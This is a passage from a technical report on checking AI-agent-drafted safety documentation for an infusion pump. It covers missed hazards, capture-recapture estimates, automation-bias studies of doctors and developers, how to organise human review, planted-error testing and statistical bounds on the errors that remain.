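**Complaint and recall data** provide evidence of failures that the analysts may not have imagined. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two hospital teams that had each analysed the use of two antibiotics. The hospitals' database contained 22 relevant incidents, and the teams had foreseen only 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found that 13 of 38 incidents reported at a cancer centre matched none of the failure modes on the staff's list. Most of the 13 were delays or appointment problems, and the staff added four failure modes afterwards.

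The pump maker can make the same comparison before release 1.1 reaches a hospital. The FDA's guidance lists over-infusion, or delivering too much drug, among the most frequently reported pump problems. The agent's additions cover only under-infusion, so an engineer should ask how the new threshold could cause over-infusion. The maker can also look up adverse events and recalls for similar devices in the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database. But staff do not report every incident, and a new design can create hazards that no database contains, so the engineer should not remove a hazard from the list just because a search finds nothing.

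**Attacking the safety argument** is another way to look for missing hazards. For infusion pumps, the FDA recommends a safety assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the maker has dealt with the pump's hazards. Several papers in the 90-paper review had models look for defeaters, meaning doubts about a safety claim or arguments against it. For example, the pump's argument might claim that a blocked line is safe once the alarm has brought a nurse to clear it. A second model, told to describe how a patient could still come to harm, might point out that clearing the line can release the drug held in the stretched tubing into the patient all at once.

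Having a second model attack the hazard analysis can expose an omission because the second model does not have to stay within the agent's list. It can also produce dozens of vague objections that take hours to read. Gangopadhyay and colleagues regard such critiques as aids for the reviewer, not as proof. If the second model finds no defeater (a reason to doubt the analysis), that may only be because it has the same gap in its knowledge as the agent.

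### Estimating how many hazards nobody has found

Comparing two separate lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second group. If few in the second group have marks, the population must be large. Software engineers have applied the same reasoning to faults found by different inspectors.

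The pump agent found 20 hazards and the engineers found 15, with ten on both lists, so together they found 25. The agent found ten of the engineers' 15, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the hazards, its 20 represent two thirds of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

About five hazards would then be missing from both lists. For small numbers, statisticians often prefer the Chapman formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end (*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, 2026). Here it gives 21 × 16 ÷ 11 − 1, or 29.5 hazards in total. With lists this short, chance could easily move the estimate by several hazards.

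*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) applied capture-recapture to hazard analyses of a service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two matched groups of five staff examined the service on the same day. One group spent two hours using a guide-word method and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours using a form of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and found 72. Each group found fewer than half of the other's risks, and together they found about 110. From the overlap between the two lists, the Chapman formula gives an estimate of 190 risks in total.

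The estimate depended heavily on what counted as the same risk. The researchers counted each partial match as half a match. Counting them as full matches would have given a total of about 150, and ignoring them would have given about 260. In the pump example, an engineer who overlooks two matches because they are worded differently would raise the estimate from 30 to about 38. People should therefore compare what the entries mean, not only how they are worded.

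#### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The calculation assumes that a hazard found in one analysis is no more likely to be found in the other. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) notes that this assumption is often doubtful and can bias the result. If the engineers read the agent's list first and copied all 15 of their hazards from it, the formula would give a total of 20 × 15 ÷ 15 = 20. Nothing would appear to be missing, although the engineers had contributed no new information.

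The estimate can be too low even if nobody copies. Suppose the pump has 60 hazards, 20 obvious and 40 obscure, and each analysis finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. On average, each list contains 20 hazards and the two share 13.2. The formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 13.2, or about 30, which is half the true number. The lists overlap so much because both analyses find the same obvious hazards.

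Hazards that neither analysis could find do not affect the estimate. In the warfarin study, both groups worked from the same diagram, which covered only tasks within the service. Both lists largely omitted communication with family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a major problem, and neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries. The figure of 190 is therefore weak evidence about risks outside that diagram.

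Two language models are likely to miss more of the same hazards than two people would. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models that assessed cancer research tended to name the same limitations, while experts named different, complementary ones. A maker that compares two models' hazard lists could therefore find a large overlap and underestimate how many hazards are missing. Lists from an agent, an engineer and a nurse would be more informative, but three lists may still be too few. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate in software inspections at four inspectors.

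If the estimate is well above 25, the pump maker has a reason to keep searching, but it should not stop just because the estimate is close to 25.

### Why a model's risk scores need their own justification

Finding a hazard does little good if the maker then ignores it because of a low score. In the radiotherapy experiment, Nair and colleagues had the models score the 79 new failure modes, and experts then rescored them without discussing the models' scores.

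| Average score | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detectability | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Risk priority number | 110 | 36 |

Part of this difference arose because the team kept the higher score when two models proposed the same failure mode. The models also ranked the risks differently, which the maker couldn't correct just by adjusting for their extra caution. The two rankings agreed on which of two randomly chosen failure modes was riskier about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

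A model's rating can also change after a follow-up prompt. Iyenghar's study rated the reliability each safety function needed, from a (lowest) to e (highest). ChatGPT first gave the correct level, d, for preventing collisions between transport vehicles and workers. After a prompt about further safety measures, it lowered the level to c, and the experts had to change it back to d.

Expert scores are not a perfect standard either. Shebl and colleagues found no significant correlation between the hospital teams' scores and the ratings in the incident database. They also criticise multiplying severity, occurrence and detectability to get a risk priority number. A severity score of 8 means worse harm than a score of 4, but not twice as much, so the product has no clear meaning. Scores of 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detectability give 192, and so do scores of 8, 3 and 8. At the cancer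 centre that Gilmore and Rowbottom studied, treating the wrong patient had a severity of 10 but a risk priority number of only 40, while unnecessary breathing coaching during a scan had a severity of 5 and the highest risk priority number, 400.

The pump maker should therefore require a reason and a source for each score. The severity of the surge depends on the drug. An extra 0.45 mL of salt water is harmless, but the same volume of a concentrated blood-pressure drug may not be. A clinician has to judge the worst drug and concentration that the pump's instructions allow.

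Estimating the probability requires several figures. Suppose a line blocks in 2% of infusions, nurses clear half of the blockages without first relieving the pressure, and 5% of infusions contain a drug for which a surge is dangerous. If these are independent, a dangerous surge occurs in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of infusions, or one in 2,000. The agent can propose this calculation, but the maker has to take the first figure from pump logs, the second from watching nurses at work and the third from pharmacy records. The maker must also check whether the figures are independent, since nurses may take more care with dangerous drugs. If the agent writes only "probability: 2 out of 10", a reviewer can't check the figures or whether they are independent.

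## Human review: what reviewers catch and how to organise it

Nearly every check described so far ends with an engineer's decision. The engineer accepts or rejects a safety item, settles the cases that an LLM checker flags, and decides whether a probability is believable. How much protection this gives depends on what the engineer does, and people use the word "review" for three different acts.

| Act | What the reviewer does with the claim about release 1.1 | What it can find |
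|---|---|---|
| Reading for plausibility | Reads that the alarm sounded after 216 seconds, within a limit of 300 | Contradictions and gaps that are visible in the draft |
| Checking against sources | Opens SR-12, TR-07 and the specification for release 1.1 | The wrong release and the higher threshold |
| Approving with responsibility | Signs, and answers for the decision later | Nothing by itself |

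A signature does not show whether the person spent an afternoon reading the test reports or two minutes reading the summary. In its letter to Purolea, the FDA did not specify which of these it expected. The pump maker should therefore record the checking (who opened which version of which source) separately from the approval (who then accepted the statement), though one person can do both.

### Why a good draft is hard to review

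Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other information contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later in doctors who used decision-support software.

The same review reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

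| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

Attention also fades when a task rarely calls for a response. Suppose 1% of the pump agent's statements are wrong and an engineer checks 20 an hour. Even if the engineer missed nothing, they would find an average of one error every five hours, and the checking would seem pointless in between.

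Less careful review can cancel out the benefit of a better agent. Suppose 5% of an agent's 400 statements are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, leaving four. If a new model cuts the error rate to 1% but the reviewer stops checking, there are still four errors left.

It is less certain how quickly people's attention falls as errors become rarer. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a maker would tolerate from an agent. If rare errors are harder to notice, reviewers may do worse in ordinary work than in such experiments.

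### Doctors working with flawed AI output

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in drafts much like those an agent might produce. According to the summary of the study in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

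Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists four errors in AI-drafted replies to patients: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 doctors reviewing the drafts missed each error. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

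Nobody in the study wrote replies from scratch, so some doctors might also have missed the diabetic emergency without a draft. But the results show that a qualified person can read and edit a draft and still leave a dangerous error in it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of wrong advice that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in summer 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

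Doctors given correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

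### Developers reviewing code

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) is the closest of these experiments to an engineer's work, although the AI reviewed the code and did not write it. In the experiment, 29 professional developers looked for faults that the researchers had planted in small programs. Some started from a review by GPT-4, and others from a complete list of the planted faults, which they believed an AI had written.

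| Starting point | Planted faults found (median) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 50% | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Complete list of planted faults | 100% | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews already named 42% of the planted faults on average, so the developers who began with those reviews added few findings of their own. They also looked in fewer places, commenting on 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 for developers who worked without AI. One of the faults GPT-4 missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

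The differences in time were not statistically significant, and a larger experiment with a current model might find a benefit. The first row matters as much as the comparison because it shows that, even without AI, professional developers found only half of the faults in short programs.

AI assistance does not always make people's work worse. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) studied 159 developers who wrote a small web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. It found no significant difference in security between the groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, a pilot by Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), eight doctoral students repaired security flaws. Two repairs made without AI passed the ordinary tests but left the flaw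 in place. No repairs made with AI did so, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

#### How far the results apply to engineers

An engineer who reviews a safety file has two advantages over the doctors. The engineer can open the source for the statement about SR-12 and check whether the release number matches. Design reviews are also scheduled, while doctors often answer messages between patients.

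These advantages shrink when the task requires judgement. Recognising that a child's symptoms point to diabetes is much like recognising that a higher threshold causes a surge, because in both cases nothing in the draft shows what is missing. An engineer may also have to review several hundred statements in a row, whereas each doctor in Biro's study had 18 replies.

The developers' results give no reason to think that engineers are immune to automation bias. But none of these experiments tested engineers on a safety file, so the pump maker has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate for its risk analysis instead of copying a figure of one third or one half from the experiments.

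### Warnings, training and explanations

The evidence for putting a banner such as "AI-generated, check carefully" above each draft is poor. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave freelance developers an AI assistant that recommended storing passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break easily. Of the developers warned about insecure recommendations, 32% still accepted a weak method. They believed it was secure, and many were confident in their choice.

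General training did not prevent the problem either. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of instruction on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

Explanations can also fail to help. GPT-4's code reviews located and explained supposed problems, but developers found no more planted faults with the reviews than without them. Reading and double-checking the comments took time. The agent's rationale for the pump ("216 seconds is below the 300-second limit") is accurate, but it makes the false conclusion more convincing.

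Specific instructions may work better than telling reviewers to "be careful". Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, observed developers using AI assistants to implement password storage. The developers tended to put convenience before security, but explicit instructions to focus on security led them towards safer solutions. For reviewers, a specific instruction might be "Write down the release that TR-07 tested", which has a definite answer.

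### Judging before seeing the draft

Reviewers who form their own view of the code before reading the agent's can compare the two. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends that developers inspect the code themselves before reading the AI's review. This will not save time, but it avoids steering developers towards the lines the AI chose.

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, used the same order with 50 doctors. Each doctor watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about the risk and treatment, then received GPT-4's advice and could change their answers. The researchers had recorded the first answers, so they could see what the advice changed. A maker could use such a record to check whether the agent's drafts improve its engineers' judgement or override it.

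Developers may resist working this way. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that showed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred the AI review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference does not show that they found more faults that way.

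The engineer cannot form a view of 400 separate statements in advance, so the pump maker can group them into perhaps 15 topics and have the engineer spend ten minutes on each, or two and a half hours in total. For the blockage alarm, the engineer would read the list of changes in release 1.1, see the new threshold, and note "alarm delay needs a new test". The engineer would then notice that the agent had cited an old test.

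### Opening the sources

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how much a check depends on opening the source, though its reviewer was an AI. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs that gave nine financial figures for three companies, with a limit on how many figures it could look up in the original filings.

| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
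| 9 | 100% |

Without lookups, the model could only check for plausibility, and it caught no errors. People would be more likely to catch an absurd figure, but 216 seconds looks reasonable.

Reviewers often skip this step when opening the source takes a lot of work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected scientists' opinions of AI-written reviews of research papers. In one case, an AI had found a serious fault in a paper's program, and an expert thought that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find it.

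The maker can simplify this step by displaying each critical statement beside the cited passage and the document's register entry. For TR-07, the reviewer would see "release 1.0" next to "release 1.1". The software can also refuse approval until the reviewer has opened the source. Its log will show that somebody opened TR-07, but not whether they read it.

### Showing conflicts first

If the maker's software has found that two sources disagree, the reviewer should see that first. The best evidence for this is indirect. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and traffic light based on the average rating from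 three models of different families.

Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A signal about a particular case may help even when a general warning does not, because reviewers can see where to focus. But the doctors got both cues together, so the trial does not show how much the traffic light contributed.

A traffic light can also fail dangerously by showing green for a false statement, since language models often make the same mistakes and three of them can agree that it is true. Another concern is that reviewers in the code-review experiment concentrated on the places the AI had marked. The pump maker should therefore show conflicts found by fixed rules, such as mismatched release numbers, and leave everything else unmarked instead of green. Reviewers would look at the conflicts first, then check the remaining critical statements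 in the usual way.

### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 9%. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors. In Biro's study, five of the 20 doctors noticed the diabetic emergency. For two doctors picked at random from the 20, the chance that both missed it is

(15/20) × (14/19) = 55%.

With three doctors, the figure is still 40%. A second reviewer therefore helps, but when an error is hard to recognise, they help less than the maker might hope.

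The reviewers should work separately. If one reads the other's comments first, or both start from the same AI review, they are likely to look in the same places. As with the hazard lists, an engineer and a nurse are likely to make a better pair than two engineers.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems combined found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Adding more reviewers of the same draft may therefore not help with a missing hazard, which is why the maker needs the separate search for hazards.

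### Limits on volume, planted errors and written reasons

People seem to have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Developers there submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on before it becomes part of the product. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

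The pattern is a good reason to cap the load, even though an approval without comment may follow a careful reading. The pump maker might allow 40 statements in a session, which takes two hours at three minutes each, and stop the agent from submitting more drafts when the queue is full. No experiment described here gives the right number, but the maker could compare how many errors its reviewers catch in the first and last half-hour of a session.

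**Planted errors** make this comparison possible. Before the review, a quality engineer makes some correct statements wrong, for example by changing the release they cite, and then counts how many the reviewer finds. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20, the catch rate is about 70%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find, which may help them stay alert.

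Some of the planted errors should be omissions, since Litvak's results suggest that these are the hardest to catch. The maker should tell reviewers that it plants errors, or they may feel tricked when they find out. It must keep a list of the planted errors and restore every changed statement before anyone can approve the file. It is safer still to plant the errors in a copy of the file.

**Written reasons** have less direct evidence behind them, and their value depends on what the maker asks for. A reviewer can type "checked, OK" 400 times without opening a document. If the reviewer must instead enter which release the cited test covers, they have to look it up, and a rule can compare the answer with the register. Writing reasons for 400 statements at 30 seconds each adds more than three hours, so the maker may want to require them only for critical statements.

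A careless approval can also cause errors in later steps. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent links a small change to the wrong issue and a developer approves the link without reading it. Other agents then summarise the change incorrectly and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise. A written reason for the link would at least show where the mistake began.

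### What it costs to check 400 statements

Suppose the documentation for release 1.1 contains 400 statements that need a source, and a reviewer takes three minutes to open the source, find the passage and compare it:

400 × 3 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours.

A second reviewer for every statement brings this to 40 hours. The agent may have written the draft in minutes, so review now takes most of the time. HAIMEDA's expert also spent twice as long on the final review as before, though less time overall. In medicine, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and finds inconsistent time savings.

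Checking is worthwhile when the expected loss from an error exceeds the effort of checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, and an error that gets through wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking everything is therefore worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contain an error. For a single statement in the pump's file, which takes three minutes to check, the same ten-hour loss gives a threshold of 3/600, or one error in 200 statements. If an error leads to a recall that takes 2,000 hours of work, the threshold falls to one in 40,000, without counting the harm to patients. These thresholds assume that the check always finds the error, and they double if it finds only half of the errors.

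So the maker should check every statement that could affect safety and can spend less effort on the rest. It might sort the 400 statements as follows.

| Group | Statements | Review | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: alarm limits, test results, risk controls, safety class | 80 | Two reviewers, working separately | 8 hours |
| Ordinary: other requirements and design facts | 120 | One reviewer | 6 hours |
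| Low risk: document history, general descriptions | 200 | One reviewer checks a random sample of 20 | 1 hour |

The total is 15 hours, a quarter less than having one person check everything, and the critical statements receive twice the attention. But nobody checks 180 of the statements. If 2% of them are wrong, three or four errors remain in the file.

Finding no errors in a sample is only limited evidence that the other statements are correct. Even if 26 of the 200 low-risk statements were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

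The greater danger is that a critical statement is sorted into the wrong group. If the agent's sentence about SR-12 is placed among the low-risk statements, perhaps because it appears in a general description of the pump, there is a 90% chance that nobody checks it. The agent should therefore not sort the statements alone. A fixed rule can put any statement that mentions an alarm, a limit, a test or a risk control in the critical group, and an engineer can skim the low-risk group for anything the rule missed. Skimming takes about half an hour at ten seconds a statement.

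### Whether expert approval is enough

Many people in the device industry hold that agents may draft safety documents as long as experts stay in control. *Experts*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), quotes panellists at a Barcelona conference as saying that specialised AI tools can save device companies time and money but ultimately rely on subject matter experts being in charge. This position has a sensible basis, since senior engineers have long reviewed drafts by less experienced colleagues, and a qualified person's check also lowers the risk rating in the FDA's stock-control examples.

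*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues the opposite: when reviewers have more work than they can handle, institutions keep approving it, which leaves "a flow of formal approval rather than substantive review". Reviewers may pass documents in batches or judge them by the author's reputation. The paper reports no measurements of its own to support this.

Some evidence from everyday work is more favourable to expert reviewers. In live pilots covered by the scoping review, clinicians edited nearly every AI-drafted reply before sending it, unlike many of the doctors in Biro's simulation. In a trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers did barely better than chance at telling which doctors' notes had been written with a chatbot's input, so the doctors evidently did not just copy it. However, neither result shows whether the clinicians would have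 caught a serious error, because a doctor can improve the tone of a reply and still leave a wrong diagnosis in it.

The software company's figures support parts of both positions. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Yet developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes in the next two weeks. When people reviewed AI-written changes, they wrote slightly more comments than on other changes of similar size.

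This is fair evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse at that company, which makes customer-support software. It is much weaker evidence about pump software. He and colleagues point out that counting reversals and quick fixes misses many defects. The late alarm in release 1.1 appears only at low flow rates with a blocked line, so nobody would have reversed the change within two weeks.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written changes to open-source software and reported that 61% had no review and only 16% had a human reviewer. In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, people reviewed about 30% of the former and 31% of the latter, so AI authorship does not fully explain the lack of review. But a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes in those projects were instructions to an AI agent,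 compared with 2% on human-written ones. The projects studied have no legal duty to review their code, so these results show what happens when nobody enforces review and are weak evidence about regulated companies.

Experts can catch an agent's errors if they open the sources and have time to read them. But in the experiments some qualified, well-meaning people missed half or more of the errors, so an expert's approval alone is not an adequate safeguard for a statement that could affect a patient. The pump maker can rely on expert review once it has used planted errors to measure what its reviewers catch, and only up to the volume of material it tested them on. If it has 10 hours for reviewing release 1.1 and the file needs 15, it should have the agent draft less.

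## Measuring the whole chain of checks and keeping it valid

An error reaches the approved file only if every check misses it. The pump maker can estimate how many errors get that far by following a batch of statements through its checks in order. The rates in this example are assumed, and the maker would replace them with its own measurements.

Suppose the agent writes 1,000 statements and 50 of them are wrong.

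| Stage | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's draft | | 50 |
| Automated check with a 70% catch rate | 35 | 15 |
| Reviewer with a 60% catch rate | 9 | 6 |

The reviewer's 60% catch rate might come from a test that included errors of every kind. Here the reviewer has to find the 15 errors that the automated check missed, and these may be harder to find than average. If the reviewer catches only 30% of them, 10 or 11 errors remain.

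With a false alarm rate of 10%, the automated check also flags 95 of the 950 correct statements. It flags 35 wrong ones, so only 35 of its 130 flags (27%) are right. The share was similar in the Charité study, where 32% of blocks were justified.

False alarms take time and can also lead engineers to dismiss correct flags. The table assumes that somebody corrects all 35 wrong statements the check flags. If an engineer who is used to false alarms dismisses 10% of them, the six remaining errors become nine or ten. A more accurate agent makes this problem worse. If only 10 of the 1,000 statements are wrong, the same check gives 7 correct flags and 99 false alarms, so about one flag in 15 is right.

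For any number of checks, the general formula is

errors left = N × e × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₖ),

where N is the number of statements, e is the share that are wrong, and c₁ to cₖ are the catch rates of the k checks. The formula gives the right average if the maker measures each catch rate on the errors that got past the earlier checks. If it measures each check separately on a general mix of errors, it also has to assume independence, which means that the errors one check misses are no harder than average for the next. Language models often make the same mistakes as each other, and so do reviewers, so the formula will usually give too low a number when the maker relies on this assumption.

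### Sending the same errors through every check

The maker can test whether the checks are independent by planting errors in a copy of the file and sending all of them through every check. The maker has to turn off blocking in the copy, or the first check would remove errors before they reached the later ones. The reviewer should not see the automated check's flags. With 100 planted errors, the result might be as follows.

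| | Reviewer catches | Reviewer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check catches | 51 | 19 | 70 |
| Automated check misses | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

This reviewer catches 60% of all the errors but only 30% of those the automated check misses, so both figures in the first example can describe the same person. The reviewer and the automated check both miss 21 of the 100 errors, compared with about 12 if they were independent.

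Those 21 errors are the most useful result of the test because the maker can look for a pattern in them. If most involve a test with the wrong tubing, a new rule that compares the tubing may help more than a second reviewer.

The 30% figure comes from 30 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. That whole range is below 60%, so the 60% figure overstates how well the reviewer does on these errors.

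If planted errors make up 5% of the statements, a full test with 100 of them requires reviewing 2,000 statements, which takes 100 hours at three minutes each. To reduce the extra reviewing, a team can run the automated check on the planted errors first, then hide only the ones it misses in the reviewers' ordinary work over several months. This gives the catch rate used in the formula, but it does not show whether the reviewers would have caught the errors that the automated check found.

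### Building the test set

A test set should contain several kinds of error, because a check can be good at one and useless for another.

| Kind of case | Example for the pump | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real past errors | The agent cites TR-07 for release 1.1 | The maker has only the errors that somebody caught |
| Planted errors | 216 seconds becomes 261 | They may be easier to spot than the agent's own errors |
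| Omissions | The hazard analysis lacks the surge after a blockage | Somebody has to know what is missing |
| Misleading sources | TR-12, an approved report on the wrong tubing | Each one takes expert time to write |

The set also needs correct statements to measure false alarms. Some of these should look unusual, such as one with a date in a different format.

Philips, which makes medical equipment, built a similar set for the AI Airlock, a programme in which Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) studies AI products with their developers. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, Philips asked radiologists which errors mattered most. It then put five kinds of error, such as swapping left and right or reversing a negation, into 20 real and 20 synthetic radiology reports. Philips tested an LLM judge on the resulting 100 altered real reports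 and 100 altered synthetic ones. A separate set contained small controlled changes, partly to test whether the judge would ignore differences with no clinical meaning. Because the judge's answers varied, Philips ran each evaluation ten times.

The project also showed how hard it can be to agree on the right answers. Two radiologists rated how closely 20 synthetic reports resembled the originals. Only one correlation between their scores was significant, and it was negative. The sample was small, the radiologists may have needed more training, and one of them found the five-point scale too fine. Before testing anything, the pump maker should get two engineers to agree on whether each test statement is right or wrong.

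To measure omissions, the maker can borrow a method from Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that drafts summaries of hospital stays. The MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* describes how clinicians helped write 49 questions that a good summary should answer. An LLM answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary. If the notes contain an answer and the summary does not, the summary scores zero on that question. One question for the pump might be "What happens to the drug in the tubing when a blockage clears?" An engineer has to write such questions without looking at the agent's draft.

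Test cases should also resemble ordinary work. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes TORTUS, a tool that writes clinical notes from speech, and a safeguard meant to stop users from manipulating it into doing things outside its purpose. The safeguard worked well in offline tests but made no significant difference in real use, because users were not trying to manipulate the tool. Similarly, a test set full of absurd alarm delays for the pump would be a poor way to evaluate an agent whose typical error is an accurate figure from the wrong release.

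The people who adjust the agent's prompt should not see all the test cases, or they may fix only those cases. The maker can use half of the set for development and the other half to decide whether to accept a change. It also has to add new cases as its products change. Scores on the old and new sets are not comparable, so the maker should keep a fixed core of cases and report results on the new ones separately.

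#### Weighting by severity

In a single catch rate, a misspelt heading counts as much as a wrong alarm limit. Suppose the maker compares two sets of checks on 50 errors, five of which could injure a patient.

| | Errors caught | Dangerous errors missed | Minor errors missed | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks A | 46 of 50 (92%) | 3 | 1 | 301 |
| Checks B | 40 of 50 (80%) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

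The weighted score adds 100 points for each dangerous error that gets through and 1 for each minor one. Checks A catch more errors, but checks B are better for patients. The weight of 100 is a judgement, so the maker should always report the catch rate for dangerous errors alongside the score.

The MHRA reported that participants in the AI Airlock's second phase also preferred to combine the frequency and severity of errors rather than rely on a single precision figure. Clinicians there pointed out that people often can't judge how severe an error is until afterwards. When the pump maker is unsure how severe an error is, it should put the error in the higher class.

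### What a sample without errors can show

Planted errors measure how well the checks work. To estimate how many errors remain in the approved file, the maker can take a random sample of approved statements and examine each one thoroughly. The calculation for testing an agent applies here too: if the maker finds no error in *n* statements, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

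If an examiner finds no errors in a sample of 300 statements, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. If the examiner finds one error, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Both figures assume that the examiner catches every error in the sample. If the examiner catches only 60% of errors and finds none, the bound is about 1.7%.

A bound of 1% may be acceptable for document histories, but it is weak for statements about alarms, because a file of 10,000 statements could still contain 100 errors. The bound also applies only to the file as a whole. If one statement in five is critical, a random sample of 300 contains about 60 critical statements, and finding no errors in those 60 gives a bound of only about 5% for critical statements. The maker should therefore sample critical statements separately.

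Even a separate sample cannot establish very low error rates. To show that fewer than one critical statement in 10,000 is wrong, the maker would have to check about 30,000 statements and find no errors, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each. For errors that could kill a patient, the maker has to rely on checking every statement, on fixed rules, and on protection in the pump itself, such as a hardware pressure cut-off.

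#### The MHRA's exercise on hallucinations

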